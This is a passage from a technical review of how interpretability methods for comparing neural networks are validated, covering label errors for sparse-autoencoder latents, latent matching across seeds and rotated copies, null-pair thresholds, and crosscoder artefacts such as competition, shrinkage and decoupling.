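| True description | An incorrect label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual word substituted in a common idiom | Idiomatic expressions and their variations | 12 of 15 |
| Historically inaccurate years | Numbers related to historic dates | 8 of 15 |
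| Something being stopped, only when negated | Verbs related to cessation or stopping | 9 of 15 |

Of the 45 labels, 16 (36%) were incorrect. The page presents these three puzzles as examples, so this is not an error rate for all 19. All five of the incorrect labels it prints are too broad because GPT-4 identified the topic but missed the condition. GPT-4 got three of nine labels right with the original format, which lists every token beside its activation, and all nine right when it saw the plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens. On the full set of puzzles, however, the advantage of the newer formats was only borderline statistically significant.

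*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known rules. Most of them transform numbers or strings of letters. The 200 functions most similar to latents take a word and return how strongly it is associated with a concept, such as road transport, or with either of two concepts. Each of these uses a language model instructed to judge the association. The model's scores averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words, so the known answer is slightly noisy.

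To score a description, an evaluator model reads it and picks which of three words the function responds to. The other two words come from other functions, and guessing gives 33%. The results for GPT-4 on the concept functions depended on where its evidence came from:

| Evidence available to GPT-4 | Success rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only words it chose to test | 56% | 44% |
| Ten supplied words, two of them related to the concept | 89% | 11% |
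| The ten supplied words, then its own tests | 89% | 11% |

When GPT-4 chose its own words, it tended to start with common ones like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Labelling from top-activating texts avoids this problem because the texts are chosen by how strongly they activate the unit, so the 11% is the more relevant figure. It probably understates label errors, though, because a description that is too broad will usually still lead the evaluator to the right word when the two alternatives are unrelated to it. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time in this kind of multiple-choice test, but the programs it wrote to reproduce the same functions matched their outputs only 23% of the time. Some of that gap is due to the difficulty of writing exact code. Schwettmann and colleagues also acknowledge that less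 specific descriptions can pass their test.

Across the whole benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. As in the puzzles, a common failure was to find the general rule and overlook an exception, for example when a function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

Both tests used language models from 2023, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, so the error rates are of historical interest. The tendency towards broad labels may persist, because models are still prompted for a short description of what a few strong examples have in common, and those examples include no cases where the condition fails.

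A stricter test on real neurons gave a similar result. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the GPT-2 neuron labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates by this standard, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 used the concept.

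### Scoring labels after corrupting them on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They started with units from eight settings across image and language models, each paired with the concept that best describes it. Every input was marked as containing the concept or not. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they deleted half of the positive marks at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they doubled the number of positive marks by adding false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version of the test.

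Only five of the 18 scores passed. The table shows the share of units for which a selection of them fell:

| Score | Too narrow: half the marks deleted | Too broad: marks doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

The detection score is not among the 18, but it is nearly the same as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of firing inputs that the label fits and the share of silent inputs that it does not fit. The detection score estimates the first share from only the texts on which the unit fires most strongly, and the second from ten random texts. Balanced accuracy failed to register the broader label for 46% of units even when computed over all the inputs.

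The rarer the concept, the less the doubling lowers balanced accuracy, and SAE training favors latents that fire rarely. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 1,000 and the unit matches it perfectly. After the doubling, the label also covers one in 1,000 of the silent texts, so the share it excludes falls from 100% to 99.9% and balanced accuracy falls by only 0.0005. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5, and F1 from 1 to 0.67.

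This test broadens labels at random, whereas a real broad label such as "animals" adds related inputs, such as cats and horses, to the dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real parent categories and found essentially the same results.

They also ran a test with known answers. In the final layer of an image classifier, each neuron stands for one class, so its correct label is the name of that class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. Averaged over several image and language models, correlation computed on all inputs got 0.88. The same correlation computed on 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs got only 0.66, so the sampling lowered the result more than the formula did.

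To score every input, a judge would have to read far more than 20 texts per latent. It takes less work to look for counterexamples, texts that match the label but don't activate the unit. OpenAI found that labels improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description based on the activations. Tests on generated texts have the opposite bias to tests on top-activating texts, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. A text written to fit the label "black cats" will activate a cat unit, but the test won't show that texts about ginger cats do too. Combining the two kinds of text could therefore catch both errors, since generated texts expose labels that are too broad and top-activating texts expose those that are too narrow.

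Units with several unrelated meanings can get labels that are too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues count a label as too narrow if it captures only one of the meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes labelling such neurons with a system of several language-model agents, reports that forcing a single description on them leads to vague generalisations, which are too broad.

### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

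A network with random weights offers a different known answer, because it has no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. Across a wide range of model sizes and several randomisation methods, the labels for the random networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) made the same comparison with Pythia-1B and found only slightly higher label scores for the trained model.

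The labels for the random networks were not necessarily wrong. Text has structure before any network processes it, so a latent in a random network could fire reliably on a particular word. "The word 'bank'" would then be an accurate label, but its high score would not show that the network had learned something about banks. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract the labelled features are.

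Their result weakens one use of the detection score in model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the score might easily identify false findings in which a latent matches no true feature. It would identify latents that fire on an incoherent mix of texts, but not those that fire consistently on something simple in the input and correspond to nothing the network learned. It also would not reveal a damaged decoder direction, as Chanin's shuffling experiment showed.

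### What a bad label does to a comparison

When each network has its own dictionary and an auditor compares the two lists of labels, a label that is too narrow tends to create a false difference. If both networks have the same chess latent, but the labelling model labels it "chess openings" in network A and "chess endgames" in network B, the auditor's report will list two differences that don't exist. Wrong labels also create false differences, and these are harder to recognise as errors because the description has no connection to the real feature.

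Labels that are too broad tend to hide true differences. Suppose A has a unit that fires on "stop" only when it is negated, as in the third puzzle, while B's unit fires on any mention of stopping. If both are labelled "verbs related to cessation or stopping", the lists will agree despite the difference. This is the more worrying error for an audit, because a condition, such as a trigger that has to be present, may be what distinguishes a dangerous feature from a harmless one. The puzzles produced this error most clearly, and the detection score is worst at catching it.

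These tendencies have exceptions because the outcome depends on both labels. Identical units can look different if one network's unit gets a broad label and the other's gets an exact one. In the puzzle about inaccurate years, one prompt format gave a correct label in two of three attempts. If that were its true success rate, and identical units in two networks were each labelled once, exactly one label would be correct in $2\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}$, or 44%, of cases, so random variation in labelling alone can create a false difference.

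With a crosscoder, by contrast, the decoder norms determine which latents count as exclusive, so a broad label cannot change the classification, but it can make the reported difference false. If a latent for claiming to be ChatGPT is exclusive to A and is labelled "OpenAI", the report will list OpenAI as something A represents and B does not. B may well represent OpenAI too, in which case the report is wrong even though the models do differ on the latent. A label that is too narrow would be safer here, because it would describe the real difference incompletely but not falsely.

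Labels also determine which latents anyone examines further. Jiralerspong and Bricken had the labelling model flag latents whose descriptions suggested harmful content or behaviour, and prioritised those for manual analysis and steering. Steering showed what the "OpenAI" latent does to the model, but a latent with a bland, general label may never be steered.

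## Matching tested on pairs that are identical in whole or in part

A comparison with accurate labels still fails if it pairs the wrong latents or leaves a latent without its true partner. The simplest test of matching uses only one network. The experimenter trains two SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed (which determines an SAE's random starting weights), and compares the two dictionaries as if they came from different networks. Every feature is shared because there is only one network, so any latent without a partner is a false difference.

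### One network, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, which determines what makes a latent fire. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents passed. For two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, 30% passed.

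An auditor who thought the two Pythia dictionaries came from different networks would wrongly list about 19,000 latents in each as missing from the other. Checking the quality of the labels would not expose these errors. One latent had an accurate label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10.

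These errors can come from extraction rather than pairing. If the two SAEs learned different directions, a feature in one may have no partner in the other for any pairing rule to find. The test measures both stages together, as an auditor would experience them.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also used Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and report a mean correlation coefficient of 0.80 between dictionaries from different seeds. They set no threshold for a match, but 83% of their pairs have a similarity above 0.58. This conflicts less with the 42% than it first appears, partly because their dictionaries were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song, Muhamed and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, and their score ignores the encoder directions.

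Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and 10% in at most 5%.

| Test | Network | Latents | Rule for a match | Result |
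|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% matched |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% matched |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | One-to-one by decoder, no threshold | Average similarity 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Closest decoder direction, similarity at least 0.7 | About 75% matched |

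Too little training explains part of the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents was 2% with 5 million training tokens and 29% with 50 million, although even with 5 million the reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference. More data does not remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of latents that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

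Some features may also lack a unique set of directions for an SAE to find. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Many sets of directions span the same plane, and each SAE learned a different one. Similarly, the unstable latents of GPT-2 together span a space that recurs across seeds, although their individual directions do not. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this similarity does not prove that the same mechanism causes every unstable latent.

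Two dictionaries can match poorly even when both contain all the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features. The average similarity was 0.95 between an SAE and the true features, but only 0.77 between SAEs trained from different seeds. With twice as many latents as features, each SAE can learn any of several near-copies of a feature. The scoring also widens the gap, because the comparison with the true features counts only the best latent for each of the 80 features, while the comparison between seeds averages over all 160 latents.

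A researcher could therefore train several SAEs per network and report only differences in latents that reappear reliably. In GPT-2, this would discard mostly unimportant latents, since removing the unstable ones barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction. But it would also discard a disproportionate share of rare features. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity between partners was 0.96 for the most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest. The filter would be especially likely to remove a feature for a rare trigger, which extraction is already likely to miss.

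### Matching by direction and by firing

A matching method needs a measure of similarity and a rule for turning similarities into pairs. The tests above measure the cosine similarity of directions. The alternative is to run the same texts through both networks and correlate how strongly the latents fire. If latent $i$ of network A fires with strength $f_i(t)$ on token $t$, and latent $j$ of network B with strength $g_j(t)$, their correlation is

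$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)(g_j(t)-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t)-\bar g_j)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over all tokens.

The pairing rule can match each latent to its most similar counterpart, which lets several latents share one, or use the Hungarian algorithm to assign partners one to one. The choice hardly matters between dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matches with both rules, and in GPT-2 the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. The choice matters more when one dictionary splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent. If dictionary A has one chess latent and dictionary B has two, a one-to-one rule must leave one of B's without its true partner.

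The Hungarian algorithm also assigns every latent a partner, however poor the match, so its output means little without a similarity threshold. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the encoder and decoder directions can both lead to the same partner even when it is not very similar, so checking that they do does not replace the threshold.

### A copy with a rotated activation space

An experimenter can separate matching errors from extraction errors by constructing the second network and its dictionary from the first. Network B can be a copy of network A that multiplies the activations at one layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$, then undoes the rotation at the start of the next layer. B gives the same output as A on every text and represents the same features, but each feature has a different direction in the rotated layer.

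The experimenter also rotates A's SAE, so that latent $i$ has encoder direction $Qw_i$ and decoder direction $Qd_i$ in B. A rotation preserves the angle between any two vectors and their lengths, so

$$(Qw_i)\cdot(Qx)=w_i\cdot x$$

and every latent fires exactly as strongly in B as in A. The correct answer is that latent $i$ in A matches latent $i$ in B, for every $i$.

Matching by correlation recovers this answer, because each latent has a correlation of 1 with its true partner. Raw cosine similarity fails because a random rotation in 768 dimensions leaves a direction with a typical similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, to its original. Even the closest of 16,384 latents would have a similarity of only about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.7 would produce essentially no matches and the report would list the whole dictionary as different.

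With a less random rotation, cosine similarity can give a wrong match a high score. Suppose that A represents chess as (1, 0) and French as (0, 1), and that $Q$ turns the plane by 90 degrees. In B, chess becomes (0, 1) and French becomes (−1, 0), so French in A has a similarity of 1 with chess in B. The Hungarian algorithm cannot correct this, because it only maximises the total of the similarities it is given. If the method uses absolute values, as the mean correlation coefficient does, it will swap the two features and report a perfect score.

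Cosine similarity works again if the experimenter first estimates the rotation from the two sets of activations and reverses it. In this test, the estimate can be checked against the known $Q$. No such check exists for two separately trained networks, which may not be related by a single rotation or any other linear map. A crosscoder does not require estimating the rotation because it learns a separate direction for each network. Its relative decoder norms should stay at 0.5, since a rotation does not change a vector's length. But if the copy's activations were also three times as large and nobody rescaled them, the decoder lengths would be 1 and 3, and every shared latent would have a relative norm of 0.25.

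Correlation has weaknesses that the rotated copy does not expose. Two different features can fire together throughout a sample, for example if all its Portuguese texts are about Brazil. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million tokens, too few for a reliable correlation between separately trained dictionaries. Comparing two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each also requires calculating about 17 billion correlations.

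### When a match in direction is not a match in effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matching on two other kinds of altered SAE, both for vision networks. In one copy, Li reordered the latents and rescaled their weights without changing what any latent adds to the reconstruction. Matching by decoder direction recovered the original order for every latent. In another copy, Li kept the decoder directions but reassigned the encoder directions among the latents, so that each latent fired on the inputs that had previously activated a different one. Matching by decoder direction still gave every latent a partner with a similarity of exactly 1, although no latent did the same thing as its partner.

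Correlation would also fail on the copy with reassigned firing patterns. It would match every latent, with a correlation of 1, to the one that was given its firing pattern, even though their directions differ. The table combines Li's results for decoder directions with the outcomes that follow from the definitions.

| Known copy | Correct answer | Matching by raw cosine | Matching by correlation |
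|---|---|---|---|
| Latents reordered and rescaled | All match | All match | All match |
| Activation space rotated | All match | Almost none match | All match |
| Firing patterns reassigned among directions | None match | All match | All match |

To test whether paired latents affect the network's output similarly, Li removed each latent's contribution from the activations separately and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. None of the 640 sampled pairs with reassigned firing patterns passed, while all 640 pairs from the reordered copy did.

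Li then applied this test to SAEs trained from different seeds. In three settings that differed in the network, layer or dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners at random. Even among pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, about 18% failed, and in one setting 41% did.

A formula for the difference between the contributions at the layer itself helps explain why a threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $s$ the cosine similarity of the two latents' firing strengths across all inputs, and $r$ the overall size of the second latent's firing strengths relative to the first's. With decoder directions of length 1, the squared difference relative to the first latent's contribution is

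$$1+r^2-2rcs$$

If both latents fire identically, $s$ and $r$ are 1, and a decoder similarity $c$ of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, above Li's limit of 0.25. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error is $1-(cs)^2$, so a pair can stay within the limit only if $cs$ is at least 0.87. Li used this quantity to predict the outcome of the full test without running the later layers of the network, and the prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs.

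Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs that had not reached 0.7 on both similarities, and the combination worked for at most 11 of them. Even when a space recurs across seeds, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the other dictionary may therefore be unable to imitate an individual latent, because its latents must also fire on the right inputs.

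### Pairs with frozen layers

Fine-tuning a copy of a model with its early layers frozen allows a known-answer test on real activations from two different models, because both have the same activations in those layers. If an experimenter copies a 20-layer language model and fine-tunes only layers 11 to 20, a comparison at layer 8 should find no differences, and any feature it reports as exclusive to one model is a false positive. At layer 15, the same method may find features that are exclusive to one model.

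A frozen layer above a changed one, however, can produce different activations in the two models even though its weights are the same, so its features may differ too. For example, if layer 10 outputs 3 in one model and 4 in the other, and a frozen layer 11 doubles its input, layer 11 outputs 6 and 8.

The embedding table, which turns tokens into the first activations, must stay fixed along with the frozen layers. Some models also use this table to produce their output, so training the output would change the input. Both models must read exactly the same text, including any system prompt. If each model is run on its own answers, the activations will differ even at frozen layers. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training a dictionary will reveal any of these mistakes, since the result should be zero apart from rounding.

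The difficulty of the test depends on the method. If the method uses separate SAEs with different seeds, the test repeats the seed comparison, in which more than half of the latents may lack a partner. If both SAEs start from the same seed and are trained on the same data, they should come out identical, so passing the test shows nothing about the method's ability to match features. Paulo and Belrose raise a related concern about published matches between SAEs for different layers of the Gemma 2 models. Those SAEs all started from the same seed, which probably made them easier to match.

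The test is much easier for a crosscoder. When both networks have identical activations, the two reconstruction terms in its loss have the same target, so the best decoder vectors for A are also the best for B. If both decoders start with the same values, they receive the same updates, and every relative norm stays at exactly 0.5. If they start with different values, training pulls the relative norms towards 0.5. The test would be harder for a design that reserves some latents for each network by fixing the other network's decoder vector at zero, because any reserved latent that fires would be a false exclusive feature.

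### The null test of Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* trains a crosscoder to emphasise small differences between a model and its fine-tuned copy. Because this method might find differences where there are none, the experimenters also tested it on a null pair, two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and examined the latents not designated as shared.

These latents all had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506. None passed the checks that the experimenters use on real comparisons, which are steering the model with a latent and reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the method does not produce false signs of fine-tuning.

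The narrow range of norms is good evidence that training did not create exclusive latents. But identical activations make this outcome likely, and *Delta-Crosscoder* reports only one null pair and no null results for the competing methods. These results therefore cannot show that the new method produces fewer false differences than an ordinary crosscoder, which might also have passed the test.

The steering check adds little. A latent for French should push both copies towards French, so successful steering would not reveal a difference between them. With no inserted behaviour to look for, it is also unclear what a false success would have looked like. The selection rule is a problem too, because in real comparisons the experimenters take the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms, whatever those norms are. Applied to the null pair, it would return three latents, all false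 positives. Rejecting them requires either a threshold or a judgement after steering.

### From a null pair to a threshold

A null pair can supply that threshold. The experimenter runs the method on it with the same layer, dictionary size, texts and training settings as in the real comparison, and records how far each latent's relative norm lies from 0.5. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* null test, the largest deviation was 0.008, so with a threshold based on it, the method would report only latents below 0.492 or above 0.508. In one real comparison, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, or 0.525 on this scale. That is well above 0.508, but under the usual cut-offs of 0.8 or 0.95 the method would have reported no latents.

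One null run is too few to set the threshold reliably. Suppose the experimenter makes $m$ null runs with different seeds and uses the largest deviation in any of them as the threshold. If the real pair were also identical, its largest deviation would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the $m+1$ runs, so

$$P(\text{at least one false difference})=\frac{1}{m+1}$$

With one null run, that probability is 50%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 runs.

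An auditor who can tolerate some false findings could choose a lower threshold and estimate the false discovery rate instead. If an average of three latents pass the threshold in null runs and 30 pass it in the real comparison, about three of the 30, or 10%, are probably noise.

Both calculations assume that shared latents vary as much in the null pair as in the real one. They probably vary more in the real pair, because fine-tuning can slightly change the strength of many features that both models retain. If so, a threshold set using identical copies is too low. Fine-tuning two copies on the same harmless data with different seeds would give a more realistic amount of variation, but the copies might then have real differences, so the correct answer would no longer be certain.

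Passing the threshold also does not make a latent exclusive to one model. At a relative norm of 0.525, one decoder vector is only about 11% longer than the other, so the latent helps reconstruct both models' activations. The null pair therefore supports the claim that something about the feature has changed, but not that one model has the feature and the other lacks it. A null pair also cannot reproduce the error that Minder and colleagues describe, in which the sparsity penalty erases one network's vector for a feature that both represent. The penalty treats both vectors alike when the activations are identical, so exposing that error requires a pair of networks that differ.

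## Synthetic pairs that explain why crosscoders misjudge exclusive features

In a synthetic pair, the experimenter chooses how the two networks differ. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built such a pair to explain two patterns in Anthropic's comparisons of real models. First, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them fired on seemingly unrelated texts. Second, the two real models in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds new features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

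### The toy model and its two settings

The toy model generates synthetic activations for two networks, A and B. The experimenters set how many features are shared and how many are exclusive to one network, how often the features fire, and how strong they are. They then train an ordinary crosscoder on the activations.

| | Ample latents | Scarce latents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
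| Exclusive features in each network | 75 | 100 |
| Planted features in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per planted feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Do exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The toy model reproduced the three groups of relative decoder norms seen in real pairs. As expected, rotating the shared features further between the two networks lowered the cosine similarity between each shared latent's two decoder vectors. But exclusive latents fired unusually often only when latents were scarce, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that competition for places in the dictionary causes the frequent firing. They expect the same competition in real models, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold everything a model represents.

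### Competition for places in the dictionary

Suppose that each time a latent fires, it reduces the reconstruction error in one network by $g$ and adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty. A shared latent does both in two networks. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of samples, its net value to the training loss is

$$V_{\text{shared}}=2p(g-c),\qquad V_{\text{exclusive}}=p(g-c)$$

When $g$ is larger than $c$, a shared latent is worth twice as much as an exclusive one that fires equally often. This makes no difference if there are enough latents for every feature with a positive value, but otherwise training fills the dictionary with the most valuable latents first. If $g-c$ is 1 and the last place goes to a latent worth 0.002, a shared feature needs to fire on 0.1% of samples to get a place, and an exclusive feature on 0.2%. An exclusive feature that fires on 0.15% of samples is therefore left out,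 while an equally common shared feature is included. As a result, the remaining exclusive latents fire more often on average, and the comparison misses the rarer differences.

This argument predicts a factor of about two, well short of the factor of ten in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that an exclusive latent can also be worth learning because it encodes more information, which would explain why many of them fire on unrelated texts. But blending features into one latent helps only if their directions overlap or they often fire together. Take two exclusive features of A that fire equally often but never together, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity of their directions. A single latent for both does best with a direction halfway between them, which removes a share $(1+s)/2$ of the squared error that each feature causes. The total is $1+s$ times what an exact latent for one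 of them would remove. If the directions are at right angles, $s$ is 0 and blending gains nothing, even before the extra sparsity penalty.

Comparing the two settings also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of latents, because the number of features differs too. Even the scarce setting has more latents than features, so competition for latents must arise because some are wasted, for example on duplicates. Exclusive features make up about 30% of the planted features in both settings, whereas the crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet classed at most 1% of its latents as exclusive.

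The toy model makes the competition argument plausible, but the experimenters report only distributions of firing frequencies, relative norms and cosine similarities. Because they knew every planted direction, they could also have reported a recovery rate (the share of the 200 exclusive features that the crosscoder found) and a false discovery rate (the share of exclusive latents that were blends).

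### Why real pairs have equal numbers of exclusive latents

The toy model did not reproduce the equal numbers. When the experimenters planted more exclusive features in one network than in the other, the crosscoder's exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so crosscoders do not produce equal numbers by themselves. Comparisons of open models don't show equal numbers either. A crosscoder that other researchers trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 265 latents exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model.

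The training text was one possible cause, since a large share of chat transcripts might activate chatbot features in both of Anthropic's models. Training without any transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then tried a variant of the toy model in which all features come from a common pool, so none belongs to only one network. Each feature has a probability of co-activation. At 1, it always fires in both networks together, and at 0, it fires in each network independently. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability of co-activation as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two networks.

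A shared feature can look exclusive in a crosscoder because each latent has only one firing strength for both networks. Suppose a latent fires whenever a feature is active in A, but the same feature is active in B only 10% of those times. A full-length decoder vector for B would wrongly add the feature the other 90% of the time. The length that minimises B's squared error is 0.1 of the full length, and the sparsity penalty pushes it lower. The latent becomes exclusive to A, and B gets its own latent for the same feature for the same reason.

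Fine-tuning could easily have this effect. A base model might represent refusal when an assistant declines a request, while the chat model already represents it when reading the request. Both models have the feature, but an auditor would see a refusal latent exclusive to each. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call their variant crude and claim only that it may explain part of the symmetry. Its result as a known-answer test is still clear, because both networks contain every feature. Each latent reported as exclusive is therefore a false difference if "exclusive" means that the other network lacks the feature. Reporting that the networks use the feature in different contexts would be correct, but an auditor cannot distinguish that from absence using a relative decoder norm.

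### Designated shared features

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve a small set of latents, $S$, for shared features. Each has the same decoder vector in both networks and a much lower sparsity penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before:

$$L=\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

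They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. Because the formula counts a designated latent's vector once instead of twice, its penalty is only 5–10% of that for an ordinary shared latent of the same strength. A designated latent can therefore fire often and represent much of what the two networks have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other latents to do so.

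In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared latents normally do. Most had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had equal numbers of exclusive latents, as expected if the symmetry comes from differences in when features fire.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the penalty ratio that produced normal firing frequencies. They do not report whether the modified crosscoder finds more of the planted exclusive features in the toy model. Latents that are easier to interpret are useful to an auditor, but an auditor who relies on them could still misidentify which network has the feature.

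The ratio needed also depends on the pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* applied the same design to a small mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and a small dense model, trained separately from scratch. Ratios of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions with too many active latents, and a ratio of about 0.7 was needed. The paper suggests that separately trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned copy. At the higher ratio, latents exclusive to the MoE model fired more often than shared ones, but latents exclusive to the dense model fired less often. Competition alone would make both groups of exclusive latents fire more often, so something else must also affect their firing frequency.

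### Complete shrinkage

Competition makes a crosscoder miss exclusive features. Minder and colleagues describe two ways the sparsity penalty causes the opposite error, making shared features look exclusive. They call the original design, which penalizes the length of decoder vectors, the L1 crosscoder.

Complete shrinkage can occur when a feature is weaker in one network than in the other. For a feature that always fires at the same strength, the effect follows directly from the loss. Let $s_B$ be the feature's true strength in B and $x_B$ the strength with which the crosscoder reconstructs it. Training minimises $(x_B-s_B)^2+\lambda x_B$, which gives

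$$x_B=\max\left(0,\;s_B-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

and the same formula holds for A. The penalty takes the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from both networks, and a feature weaker than that disappears completely.

Suppose a refusal feature has strength 1.0 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The crosscoder reconstructs it at 0.7 in the chat model and at 0 in the base model. The true strengths would give a relative norm of 1.0/1.3, or 0.77, which is below the cut-off Minder and colleagues use to class a latent as exclusive (it corresponds to about 0.83). The crosscoder gives it a relative norm of 1. The feature is still present in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

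An experimenter could measure how often this happens by planting a shared feature at different strengths in a synthetic pair of networks. The toy model allows this, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report testing it.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the base model's share of a feature is in the reconstruction, but under other latents. Suppose both models represent "this is a joke" with the same direction. On some texts the feature is active in both models, on others only in the chat model, and on others only in the base model. The clearest dictionary would have three latents, one for each case. The crosscoder can also manage with two, one that covers all the chat model's occurrences and one that covers all the base model's. On a text where both models represent the joke with strength $\alpha$, and with decoder vectors of length 1, the two solutions compare as follows:

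| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Exact | Exact |
| L1 penalty | $\alpha(1+1)=2\alpha$ | $\alpha(1+0)+\alpha(0+1)=2\alpha$ |
| Latents active on this text | 1 | 2 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

The L1 loss is the same for both dictionaries, so it doesn't favour the clearer one. If the number of latents is limited, the two-latent solution is better because it frees a latent for another feature. Both of its latents have relative norms at the extremes, so the auditor's report lists "jokes" as exclusive to each model. This resembles the co-activation variant of the toy model, except that the equal penalties now explain why the crosscoder gains nothing from a separate latent for cases where both models use the feature.

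### Measuring the artefacts with latent scaling

To see how common these artefacts are, Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They then tested each latent that the norms marked as exclusive to the chat model, using a method they call latent scaling. It takes the latent's firing strengths $f(t)$ and its decoder vector $d$ for the chat model, and finds the multiple of them that best fits a target $y(t)$ in either model:

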